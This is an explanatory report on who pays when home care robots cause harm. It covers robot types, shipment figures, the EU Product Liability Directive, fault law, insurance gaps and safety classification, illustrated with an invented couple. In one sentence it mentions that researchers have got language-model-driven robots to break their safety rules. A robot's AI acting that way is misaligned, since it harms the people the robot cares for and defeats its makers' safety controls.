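# Insurance and warranties for companion and care robots

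## What care robots do, who is involved and how losses are paid for

A care robot assists, monitors or keeps company with a person in a home or care facility, and does some of this without anyone steering it. The term covers both a furry mechanical seal that sits on a nursing-home resident's lap and a two-legged robot that empties the dishwasher. A care robot can cause a loss if it knocks someone over, fails to raise the alarm after a fall, films a visitor without consent, or stops working because its maker shuts down a server. Who pays depends on liability law, insurance and warranties, which leave more gaps in coverage than a buyer would probably expect.

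### The machines

*Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides care robots into socially assistive robots, which provide company and conversation, and assistive robots, which do physical jobs. PARO, a socially assistive robot shaped like a baby seal, moves its head and flippers and makes noises when someone strokes it or speaks to it, but it can't travel. Pepper, a child-sized humanoid on wheels from SoftBank and Aldebaran, talks and gestures. ElliQ, a simpler talking companion from Intuition Robotics, sits on a table, starts conversations and gives reminders. Pepper could topple onto someone, but socially assistive robots are generally more likely to upset people or compromise their privacy than to injure them.

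Robots that do physical work carry greater risks. An and colleagues name Lio, from F&P Robotics, and Care-O-bot, from a German Fraunhofer institute, as examples of robots for transfers (such as from bed to chair), walking support, medication and fetching. A lifting aid holds a person's whole weight, so a motor fault can cause it to drop the patient. The Japanese institute RIKEN built a bear-faced prototype for this job, Robear, in 2015. Monitoring robots don't touch the people they watch. Amazon's Astro, introduced in 2021, drives round the house with a camera on a mast and lets a relative look in by phone. Such a robot may film too much, or miss the fall the family bought it to detect.

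The best-known general home humanoid is NEO, made by 1X. The company's product page, *NEO*, lists a height of 5 feet 6 inches, a weight of 66 pounds, a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second and four hours of battery life. It says the robot can lift 154 pounds, carry 55 pounds and hold an arm payload of 18 pounds, though 1X advertises it for chores, not for moving people. Soft polymer wraps the body and covers the joints so that fingers cannot get caught. 1X also gives a head injury criterion, a crash-test index of how violently a blow accelerates the head, of under 250. That offers some reassurance about a knock on the head but does not help in assessing falls, such as when a frail person stumbles over the robot and breaks a hip.

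NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. The purchase price includes a three-year warranty and premium support, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Subscription payments reach $20,000 after about 40 months, four months after a buyer's warranty ends. Ian Stewart, a product liability lawyer writing for CLM, an association of insurance claims professionals, gives a price of $4,900 for Unitree's entry-level R1. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a robotics newsletter, lists Unitree's larger H2 at $29,900 and a planned home robot called Voxel at a projected $20,000, with deliveries in 2028 or later.

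It is unclear how much NEO can do by itself. In October 2025, DroneXL (2025) reported that every chore needed a remote operator who watched the home through the robot's cameras. 1X has since promised "basic autonomy" for early owners, plus scheduled sessions in which a 1X operator supervises tasks the robot hasn't learned. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, credited NEO with good hands (touch sensing and force control) but found that it still lacked reliable autonomy. The CLM article puts NEO's autonomy at roughly 60 to 70 percent without giving a source, and OODA Loop notes that 1X has not specified which functions will work without a human. Owners can also pilot the robot from anywhere with a phone and a virtual-reality headset. After an accident, everyone involved will therefore want to know who or what was controlling the robot, since it might have been software, a 1X operator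 or a relative in another place.

### How many are in use

Available counts suggest that very few care robots are sold for use at home. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, registered 536 such sales in 2024, out of about 20.1 million consumer robots (*Executive Summary World Robotics 2025*, 2025). Some companion robots may be counted in other categories, but even ten times as many sales would be a tiny market. An and colleagues describe the technology in care facilities as still largely exploratory or in small pilots.

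Humanoid shipments are much larger, but they don't measure home use. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's nine-month total passed 38,000. Counts differ between sources. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares the 22,000 with another firm's 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone.

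Whichever count is right, few of the robots went to homes. In Counterpoint's breakdown of first-half shipments, entertainment, research and data production together made up over 60 percent, service and guidance about 19, manufacturing 13 and warehousing 5. That leaves at most 3 percent, or roughly 700 machines worldwide, for every other use, although the "data production" share may include a few home robots. IDC (2026) also found that more than 85 percent of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

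A shipped robot is not necessarily in use. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only the low thousands were working. The robotics federation's figure for 2025 is about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold for commercial and professional work outside research and entertainment. Its press release, published in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), adds that most current applications are specialised and often need a human at the controls.

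Stewart writes in the CLM piece that many of the new humanoids are consumer products "being used in homes today", but the examples show more limited use than that suggests. Figure AI put its third-generation robot into homes for early testing in late 2025, and 1X was planning to deliver NEO by December 2026. An insurer pricing cover for such a machine has almost no past claims to work from.

### An example household and the parties around it

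An invented household serves as the example throughout. Joan is 82 and lives with her husband Peter, who has dementia. She has bought a humanoid robot for $20,000. It tidies, fetches things and reminds Peter to take his tablets, and Joan relies on it to call for help if one of them falls. Its speech, updates and remote operators all depend on the maker's online service. Without that service, the robot can do little more than stand up. Their daughter Claire lives in another city and holds a power of attorney, a document that authorises her to act on Joan's behalf. An aide from a home-care agency comes on weekday mornings. Joan has an ordinary home insurance policy and has not told the insurer about the robot.

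| Party | Role | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Designs and builds the robot, and usually runs its online service and remote operators | The manufacturer |
| Software supplier | Provides the AI model or other code inside the robot | The company behind the robot's speech |
| Seller | Makes the contract of sale with the buyer | The manufacturer's online shop |
| Owner | Holds title to the robot | Joan |
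| Principal | The person on whose behalf the robot acts and whose instructions it follows | Joan |
| Care recipient | The person the robot looks after | Peter, and at times Joan |
| Care provider | Gives care for pay | The agency and its aide |
| Legal representative | Has legal power to act for someone who has died or lost capacity | Claire, if Joan loses capacity |
| Insurer | Takes on a defined loss in return for a premium | Joan's home insurer; the maker's liability insurer |

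The people in these roles can change. If Joan had subscribed instead of buying, the maker might still own the robot. In a nursing home, the facility would own it and staff might give most of the instructions. If Claire puts on the headset for ten minutes to find her father's glasses, she is the operator for that time and may be responsible for what the robot's arms do. The maker can also have separate suppliers for the vision chips, motors and AI model, so according to CLM, even a simple hardware failure is likely to need forensic engineering. Peter's position is awkward because he spends more time near the robot than anyone else but has not agreed to anything.

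### Six kinds of loss

In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) sort the risks of AI in physical machines into physical, informational, economic and social ones. Their list is for governments and includes job losses and the concentration of power, which no household policy could pay for. Sorting by what someone has lost is more useful for settling a claim in Joan's house.

Physical injury is the most obvious risk. Peter could trip over the robot in the dark, or it could drop a pan on his foot. Perlo and colleagues trace accidents to badly specified goals, hardware faults and misjudging physical situations, as when a robot sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table. They also include deliberate misuse, since researchers have already got robots that run on language models to break their safety rules.

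Suppose instead that Peter falls by himself at two in the morning and the robot raises no alarm. The robot did not cause the fall, so the loss from its failure to act is only the extra harm Peter suffers by lying on the floor until Joan wakes. Somebody has to work out how much of the final injury came from that delay. The problem will come up often, because watching is a large part of what carers want from these machines. The 31 nursing assistants in Chengdu whom An and colleagues interviewed expected robots to help with safety monitoring and risk warning. By 1X's figures, a NEO running round the clock would spend about two hours a day on its charger, and a family should find out what it can detect from there.

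Law and contracts usually treat damage to the robot itself, such as a burnt-out motor, differently from damage to other property, such as a cracked worktop or a flooded flat downstairs.

Psychological harm could be Peter's terror at a figure in the bedroom doorway, or his grief when a replacement arrives that has no record of his name. Perlo and colleagues count unhealthy attachment among the social risks. An and colleagues cite evidence that companion robots improve emotional well-being, though the effect varies by robot and setting. Attachment is part of how the robots help, so one that works well for two years and then stops can cause psychological harm.

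A robot can violate people's privacy without malfunctioning. According to CLM, a humanoid can record video of each room, voices, the floor plan, faces and the way people walk. It also records the aide and any visitors. Illinois law sets damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting such biometric data without written consent. The CLM article describes a hypothetical robot that cuts a child's face, after which the family's lawyers discover that it had been filming the child's bedroom and sending maps of the house to the maker. The accident then leads to one lawsuit over the injury and another over privacy.

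The last kind of loss is interruption of care. If the robot is away for repair for two weeks and Claire pays an aide for four extra hours a day at, say, $30 an hour, she spends $1,680, even though there was no accident and nobody was hurt. For a couple who have arranged their days around the robot, this may well be the most likely of the six losses.

### Liability, insurance and warranty

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm. The law usually imposes it whether or not the two sides had a contract, so the aide with a bruised foot can claim against Joan if Joan was careless, or against the maker if the robot was defective. Product liability is a maker's or seller's duty to people harmed by a defective product. It is often strict, which means the victim need not prove carelessness but must prove a defect, under tests that vary by country. Liability covers physical injury and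 damage to property other than the robot. Claims for distress without bodily injury, or for failure to act, are harder to make. Privacy claims mostly rest on separate statutes. Product liability generally doesn't cover the robot's own breakdown or, in most cases, the cost of replacement care when nobody has been hurt.

Insurance is a contract that moves a loss to a company in return for a premium. It doesn't change who is at fault. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own loss, such as a smashed robot, and liability cover pays what the policyholder owes to someone else. An insurer that has paid a victim can often recover the money from whoever was responsible, a right known as recourse or subrogation. In principle, a policy can pay for any of the six losses if its wording covers them. Joan's home policy might pay for a visitor's injury but probably not, according to CLM, for the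 robot's unauthorised recording of the same visitor. Cyber policies tend to have the opposite gap, since most exclude bodily injury. Home liability cover also commonly excludes injuries to people who live in the house, so Peter, the most likely victim, may be unable to claim on it. Where a policy doesn't mention robots, insurers speak of "silent" cover, and nobody knows whether the policy will pay until there is a claim. A few policies written for AI have begun to appear.

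A warranty concerns the machine. The statutory guarantee is the set of rights the law gives a buyer against the seller of faulty goods, regardless of the contract. A commercial warranty, like the three years that come with NEO, is an extra promise the maker or seller chooses to make. Both normally provide repair, replacement or a refund. They cover a burnt-out motor but ordinarily not a broken hip, a film of the aide or Claire's $1,680. A robot that depends on a server also has a support period, during which the maker supplies updates and online services. If that ends in the second year, Joan could have a robot that is mechanically sound and under warranty for another year but no use to her. Whether she could claim would depend on whether anyone had promised her the service as well as the hardware.

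## Working out who is liable when a robot causes harm

Someone injured in an accident with a care robot can argue that another party was careless, such as the maker in testing the robot, the care agency in training its aide, or the user in leaving the robot parked on the landing. The injured person can also bring a product liability claim, arguing that the robot itself was defective. Both arguments are harder to prove when software updates change the robot's behaviour and the evidence is stored on the maker's servers. The European Union has rewritten its product liability law partly to address this problem, and the new rules apply from 9 December 2026.

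### What the EU directive covers

Under the old 1985 law, lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles this by defining software as a product, whether it is stored on a chip, downloaded or run in the cloud. Joan's robot would have counted anyway, as a physical object, so the change matters most for the company that provides its speech software. Liability also extends to "related services", meaning digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The recitals, explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles, give health monitoring and voice assistants as examples.

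It is less clear how the directive applies to remote operators. It excludes services as such, and a person steering a robot's arms from another city may not count as a "digital service". If an operator drops a pan on Peter's foot, he would probably sue the operator's employer for carelessness as well as bringing a product claim. The directive also excludes internet access, but a robot that becomes unsafe when its connection drops can still be defective.

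The manufacturer is whoever develops or makes the product, has it made, or puts its own name on it. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole robot, and the victim can recover the full sum from either. Many humanoids come from China or the United States. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue under the directive the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU or, if neither exists, the company that warehouses and ships the robot. A shop becomes liable only if the victim asks it to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month.

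Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's liability. A care agency might well take on this liability if it retrained chore robots to lift patients and sent them out to clients. Claire would not if she loaded an add-on for her parents' own use.

Victims can claim for death, personal injury, damage to other property and the loss of private data. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that the old €500 threshold for property damage disappears, so a claim can include the cracked worktop. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which the recitals describe as certified harm that affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. Peter's fright at a figure in the doorway is therefore not enough by itself, but a diagnosed anxiety disorder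 might be.

The directive doesn't cover the robot's own breakdown, which product liability law usually excludes, and it doesn't allow claims for invasion of privacy or purely financial loss alone. Claire therefore can't recover the $1,680 she spent on an aide if the robot was only away for repair. If the robot had broken Peter's hip, the cost of extra care would probably count as a loss resulting from his injury.

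### Proving the defect

A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, rather than what any one person hoped for. Courts also consider the needs of the intended users, foreseeable misuse, recalls, cybersecurity and any ability to learn after sale. A manufacturer that designs a robot able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so arguing that the AI taught itself the behaviour is a weak defence.

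Warnings don't make a dangerous product safe. A maker that sells a robot for the homes of people with dementia has to allow for users who step backwards without looking, and a line in the manual about keeping a metre away would be a weak defence in court. A maker that sells the same robot for laundry has a stronger defence, but it weakens the more its advertisements show older people.

Peter still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but he has trouble getting the evidence. Once he has presented enough to make his claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court can require the maker to present this evidence in an understandable form and, according to the recitals, to compile new documents. It must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.

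The maker can also ask for the family's evidence, which might include footage from a kitchen camera. The directive leaves evidence held by third parties to national law, so Peter has a reason to sue the speech company as well as the maker if he thinks the company's records matter.

Several presumptions then lighten the burden of proof. The court presumes a defect if:

- the maker withholds evidence that it had to disclose;
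- the robot breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this sort of injury, which includes lacking an activity log that the law required; or
- the injury came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

When the victim has established a defect and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. In an AI case, the victim doesn't have to explain how the system works. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

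How much the fallback helps will depend on what judges consider excessive difficulty. Countries may already be starting to differ on this. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation, found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts used less demanding wording than the directive. That could help victims there, unless a court decides that it breaks the rule against national laws stricter or looser than the EU's.

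A maker can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so a maker's own ignorance is no excuse. This "development risk" defence could matter a great deal when a robot learns behaviour that no test would have revealed. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

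The victim has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. No contract term can limit or exclude this liability towards the victim, and national law cannot cap it. If Joan clicked "accept" on terms that limited the maker's liability to the price of the robot, the limit would have no effect on a claim under the directive.

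### Faults that arrive after the sale

Manufacturers have traditionally had a defence if the defect did not exist when the product left their control. That is reasonable for a kettle, because the maker cannot change it after the sale. But a company that can update a robot's software still controls how the robot behaves, and only that company can test a new version before it reaches thousands of homes.

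The new European Union rules therefore remove the defence when the fault comes from software, an update, a related service or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. They also remove it when the product lacks updates needed to keep it safe. A manufacturer that can send updates, itself or through another company, counts as having control.

The directive doesn't oblige makers to provide updates, so a maker is free to stop providing them. But if a robot that no longer gets updates injures someone, the maker can still be liable, and announcing the end of support in advance does not obviously change that within the ten-year liability period. It is less clear which missing updates can make a maker liable. The article refers to updates "necessary to maintain safety", which could include a fix for clumsy walking, but the matching recital is mostly about cybersecurity.

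Suppose instead that the maker sends a fix and Joan never installs it. Under the recitals, installation is then beyond the maker's control, so the maker can use its old defence again, but only for a fault that was not there at the start. The maker could also ask for compensation to be reduced if the injured person was at fault. But Peter didn't refuse anything, and a court generally can't reduce his compensation because a third party, here his wife, contributed to the accident.

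A large enough update can restart the ten-year period. If an update changes what the robot does in a way the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also raises the risk or creates a new hazard, the law treats the updated robot as a new product from that day. Routine updates do not restart the period.

### The start date and the national laws

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally applied its new liability rules to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026" and kept the old rules for products from before that date, which left out products first sold that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published on 7 May, changed the start of the new rules to after 8 December. EU product law generally treats each unit separately, so a robot delivered in November 2026 falls under the old rules, while an identical one first supplied on 9 December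 falls under the new rules.

A directive binds governments, and victims sue under the national law that implements it. By Reed Smith's count in late summer 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their national laws, twelve other countries had drafts, and seven had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since finished its law too. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) listed the Bundestag vote for 8 October, and Januschewsky reports that the bill passed that day and that the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria closed its consultation on 12 November but had not put a government bill before parliament by 4 December.

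Delay in transposing the directive matters to victims because, until it is transposed, nobody can normally enforce it directly against a private company. An Austrian court would have to interpret existing law as closely to the directive as that law's wording allows, and the victim might then have a claim against the state for the delay. Much is unsettled even in Germany. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will have to decide when a software error justifies compensation.

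### Fault claims and the abandoned AI Liability Directive

Peter cannot use the product directive to claim against a care agency whose aide put the robot in the wrong mode, because the agency made no product. He has to claim under national fault law and prove carelessness, harm and a causal link. When AI is involved, proving the link means showing that the carelessness affected what the system did and that this hurt him.

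In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, even before a lawsuit began, and presume a breach of duty if they refused. The claimant would have had to show that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the harm, and that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. The court would then have presumed that the breach had influenced the system, if this was reasonably likely. For AI outside the high-risk class, the presumption would have applied only if the court found that proving this link was excessively difficult.

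The proposal gave private users more protection. The presumption would have applied to Claire only if she had materially interfered with the robot's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to. The proposal was fairly modest, since claimants would still usually have had to establish fault. But it also covered missing outputs, which would have suited a family suing a care home after an AI monitor failed to report a fall.

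The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

Members of the European Parliament debated whether to revive the withdrawn directive on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for it to be reversed. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. She compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" rather than innovation. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force.

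The product directive already covers chargers and, from 9 December, AI systems that injure people, so Van Sparrentak's charger is not a good argument for a new act. The stronger case for revival is someone who uses AI carelessly but didn't make it, such as the agency's aide. Kokalari's reply doesn't address that case either. The AI Act sets duties for companies and fines for breaking them, but those fines go to a regulator and don't compensate Peter for his hip.

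### The United States, Britain and Japan

American product liability is mostly state law, and lawyers usually plead several theories together. A manufacturing defect occurs when a robot departs from the maker's own design, such as a cracked gear in one robot out of a thousand. Liability is strict, so the maker is liable even if it inspected the robot carefully. A design defect affects every unit. Many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, while others also ask what ordinary consumers expect. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a victim who shows that the design caused the injury can require the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Failure to warn covers missing or poor instructions about foreseeable dangers.

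Negligence concerns conduct rather than the product. Courts often compare the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Omitting the precaution is careless when B is less than P × L. Suppose a ring of touch sensors costs $40 per robot and would prevent one $60,000 hip fracture for every 1,000 robots sold. P × L is then $60 per robot, which exceeds the $40 cost, so leaving the sensors out looks careless. Courts weigh alternative designs in a similar way in design-defect claims, and the two theories overlap heavily in practice.

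American law is less settled than the EU's on software and updates. A humanoid is plainly a product, but a company that supplies only the robot's language model may argue that it provides a service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to go ahead against Character Technologies, which runs a companion chatbot, after a teenager's suicide. That was a preliminary ruling by one trial court. Strict liability normally depends on the product's condition when it was sold, so a victim harmed by a later update has to argue that the update was a new product or that the maker was negligent in releasing it. Many states also recognise a duty to warn of dangers discovered after the sale.

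British product liability law still rests on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European directive. The Act covers goods, so it is doubtful that it applies to software alone, and it has no equivalent of the new presumptions. Makers can still defend themselves by showing that the defect was absent when they supplied the product. Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 is similar in these respects. It covers movable things, including software built into a robot but not software by itself, and liability depends on the product's condition when the maker delivered it. In both countries, a family harmed by a faulty software update may have to sue for negligence instead.

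### An update and a broken hip

Suppose Joan and Peter live in Germany and their robot was first supplied after 8 December 2026. One night it installs an update that lets it carry laundry through doorways faster. The next morning, Peter steps back from the sink and the robot catches his shoulder as it turns. He falls and breaks his hip.

He sues the maker. The timing of the update, Joan's account and the hospital record probably make the claim plausible enough to obtain disclosure. His lawyers would ask for the motion log, the test results for the new version, reports of collisions in other homes, and the record of who or what was controlling the robot. The maker cannot defend itself by saying that the robot was safe when it left the factory. Blaming Peter is also unlikely to help much, because a sudden step backwards is foreseeable in a kitchen, especially in the home of someone with dementia.

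If the log shows that Claire was driving, Peter would have a fault claim against his daughter, which the family may not want to bring. He could still sue the maker if a defect, such as a delay in the headset's picture, had contributed to the accident, and Claire's part in it would not reduce what the maker owed him. If a company operator was driving, the more natural claim is against the employer for carelessness.

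If the software itself was at fault, Peter should win in Germany, unless the maker can show that the new version was as safe as people may expect. The collision alone doesn't prove a defect, because even a well-designed robot will sometimes bump into someone. But if there were a string of similar reports from the week after the update, it would be hard for the maker to explain them without a defect.

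In the United States, Peter would probably plead a design defect and point to the previous version of the software as the alternative design, since it worked and the maker had been running it the day before. American evidence rules generally stop a victim from using a repair made after an accident to prove a defect, but they don't exclude an older version. In Britain, the maker could defeat the strict liability claim altogether by showing that the defect wasn't there when the robot was supplied. Peter would then have to prove that the maker had been careless in testing the update, without the special help with proof that EU law gives victims.

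### A fall and no call for help

The other accident is Peter's fall at two in the morning, when the robot raises no alarm. Joan finds him at seven.

Under English and American common law, a bystander usually has no duty to rescue anyone, but a duty can arise when someone undertakes to help and another person relies on it. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the English Court of Appeal held an ambulance service liable after it accepted an emergency call for a woman with asthma and took about 40 minutes to arrive. By the same reasoning, a company that sells a robot with fall detection has undertaken to watch for falls. An owner's private reliance on a robot sold only to empty the dishwasher would not create such an undertaking. Much therefore depends on how the maker describes the robot's functions in its advertisements and set-up screens.

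The nearest existing product is the pendant alarm, which an old person presses to reach a call centre. American contracts for alarm services commonly state that the company is not an insurer and limit what it will pay. The best-known rulings on these clauses involve fire and burglar alarms, so they are only an analogy. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a dispatcher had disregarded fire signals from a Manhattan tower, apparently after misunderstanding an earlier call from the building. New York's highest court held that the clause protected the company against claims of ordinary negligence but not gross negligence, meaning reckless indifference to the rights of others. A year later, in *Colnaghi v. Jewelers Protection Services*, it ruled that leaving a gallery's skylight unwired was not gross negligence.

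On that scale, selling a detector that misses one fall in twenty is probably ordinary negligence at worst, and the clause would hold. A maker that knew its detector had stopped working after an update, and told nobody, looks reckless. The clauses can also apply to physical injuries. In *Schrier v. Beltway Alarm* (1987), a Maryland court upheld a limit against a shop owner who had been shot in a robbery and blamed the alarm company's response.

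Peter signed nothing, but that may not help him. In *Eaves Brooks Costume v. Y.B.H. Realty* (1990), a sprinkler ruined a tenant's stock, and the tenant sued companies that had contracted with the landlord. New York's highest court found that the companies owed the tenant no duty, partly because they could not price risks to strangers whose losses they had no way to limit. Peter could reply that he suffered a bodily injury rather than a loss of stock, and that the maker knew exactly whom the robot was for.

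Liability for a failed alarm depends largely on whether an American court treats it as a defective product or a poor service. Sellers of new products generally cannot use contract terms to escape liability for injuries caused by a defect, but providers of monitoring services often can, unless they were grossly negligent. Peter's lawyers would argue that the fall detector was a faulty part of the robot, and the maker's lawyers would argue that Joan had subscribed to a monitoring service with agreed limits.

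That argument matters less in Europe, where the related service counts as a component of the product and no contract can limit the product liability claim. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 separately prevents a business from excluding liability to a consumer for injury caused by its negligence.

The EU directive also requires courts to consider any failure of a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" to fulfil that purpose. The recital's example is a smoke alarm. A dedicated fall detector easily fits this description, but a humanoid robot that mainly tidies may not. Peter can still rely on the general test, under which the safety people may expect depends partly on how the maker presents the product. Because nobody can expect a detector to catch every fall, he would need evidence that this one did worse than the maker had led buyers to believe, or that it failed for a reason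 the maker should have guarded against.

Even a successful claim would not cover the whole bill. Suppose an alarm would have brought help by three, so the failure left Peter on the floor for four more hours. Treating the wrist he broke in the fall costs $8,000. Treating kidney damage from lying there, including the longer hospital stay, costs $22,000. The maker owes at most the $22,000, and its experts will say that some of the kidney damage would have happened in the first hour. The EU presumption about causation should help the claim here, because injury from lying undiscovered is typical of an alarm that does not sound.

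### Taking a companion away

Now suppose the maker shuts down its service and the robot no longer speaks. Peter, who had talked to it every day, stops eating and withdraws. Whether anyone owes him compensation is much less clear than in either accident.

Grief alone would not qualify under the EU directive. A doctor would have to certify psychological harm that affects Peter's general health, and dementia makes it difficult to tell what caused such harm. With such a diagnosis, he could also claim for distress, to the extent national law allows.

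The larger obstacle is finding a defect. The directive's test is safety, not fitness for use, and a robot that stops responding isn't necessarily dangerous. Peter's best argument is that the maker sold the robot to lonely and confused people, encouraged them to become attached to it, and controlled the online service on which the attachment depended, so suddenly withdrawing that service was a foreseeable danger to them. The law already recognises psychological injury and treats the service as a component. The maker would reply that the directive doesn't oblige it to provide updates, let alone companionship, and that a product doesn't become unsafe because someone misses it. This reply seems stronger for an ordinary companion robot.

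A claim in the United States would probably be even weaker. American courts restrict claims for emotional distress without physical injury, and most states do not compensate owners for grief over a pet, which the law treats as property. Courts are unlikely to treat grief over a robot more generously. The strongest claim, in Europe or the United States, would be against a maker that sold its robot as therapy for dementia, had evidence that abrupt loss made patients ill, and still switched it off overnight. If the maker had instead given six months' notice and left a basic version running offline, Peter's lawyers would struggle to say what it had done wrong.

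## Establishing which safety rules the robot must meet

Under EU law, the robot that injured Peter is presumed defective if it breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. So his lawyers and the maker's insurer both need to know which rules applied. In the EU, that depends largely on what the maker sells the robot for. Two identical robots can come under different laws if one maker advertises help with laundry and the other advertises relief from dementia symptoms.

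### Classifying the robot in the EU

A designer or underwriter can work through these questions in order:

1. Does the maker intend the robot to diagnose, prevent, monitor, treat or alleviate a disease, or to compensate for an injury or disability? If so, it is a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017.
2. Does the maker intend it, even partly, for children under 14 to play with? If so, it is a toy.
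3. Is it a household appliance or information technology equipment? If so, the law on electrical and radio equipment usually applies instead of machinery law.
4. Does it otherwise have a motor and moving parts? If so, it is machinery.
5. If none of these fits, the General Product Safety Regulation covers it as an ordinary consumer product. For consumer robots in the other classes, that regulation also fills gaps where the specific law ignores a risk.

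A medical device's intended purpose is judged from its label, instructions and advertising, so a maker that advertises its robot as calming dementia patients can't avoid the medical device rules by denying any medical use in the manual. An alarm that only reports a fall is probably not a medical device, but software that predicts falls from changes in a person's walk might be.

Medical devices fall into four classes by risk. Makers mostly assess class I devices themselves, while higher-class devices are checked by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a government. Every maker must evaluate clinical evidence and keep monitoring the device after sale. A robot that lifts a disabled person from bed to chair may be in class I, as ordinary patient hoists are, even though it could drop someone. If the robot is also machinery, it must meet machinery requirements wherever those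 are more specific than the medical device requirements.

The hardest question for a home humanoid is whether it counts as a household appliance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, excludes household appliances for domestic use if electrical or radio equipment law covers them. A washing machine is plainly excluded. A robot that Joan buys to load the dishwasher could reasonably be treated the same way, but one that steadies Peter on the stairs doesn't look much like an appliance. How the exclusion applies to a general-purpose humanoid is unsettled. An insurer should ask the maker whether it treated the robot as an appliance and why, since radio equipment law also requires a safe product but covers moving arms in far less detail.

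If the robot is machinery, the maker must assess its risks, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and remove them through design where possible before relying on guards or warnings. The robot must stay within its defined task and movement space, and losing its network connection must not create a hazard. The robot must also be stable, and it normally needs an emergency stop that creates no additional risk. This is difficult for a two-legged robot, which may fall over when the power goes off.

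The maker normally checks all this itself, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. It needs a notified body if machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. A collision-avoidance system that keeps learning in Joan's kitchen fits that description. It is less clear whether the description covers a model trained beforehand and frozen at delivery, and most robots will probably use something closer to this.

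### How the AI Act now treats similar robots differently

The EU's AI Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" AI. AI is high-risk if it is a product or a product's safety component, and a law listed in an annex to the Act requires an independent safety assessment of the product. The Act's duties apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of that annex, but mostly don't apply to those covered by the laws in Section B.

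*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I to avoid overlapping rules. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's provisions on risk management, training data, logs, human oversight, accuracy and incident reporting.

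Medical devices stayed in Section A. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them too, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, but Parliament and the member states decided against it in May 2026, according to another firm, Gleiss Lutz. The question is still open in a separate reform of medical device law. Parliament's public health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and the full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

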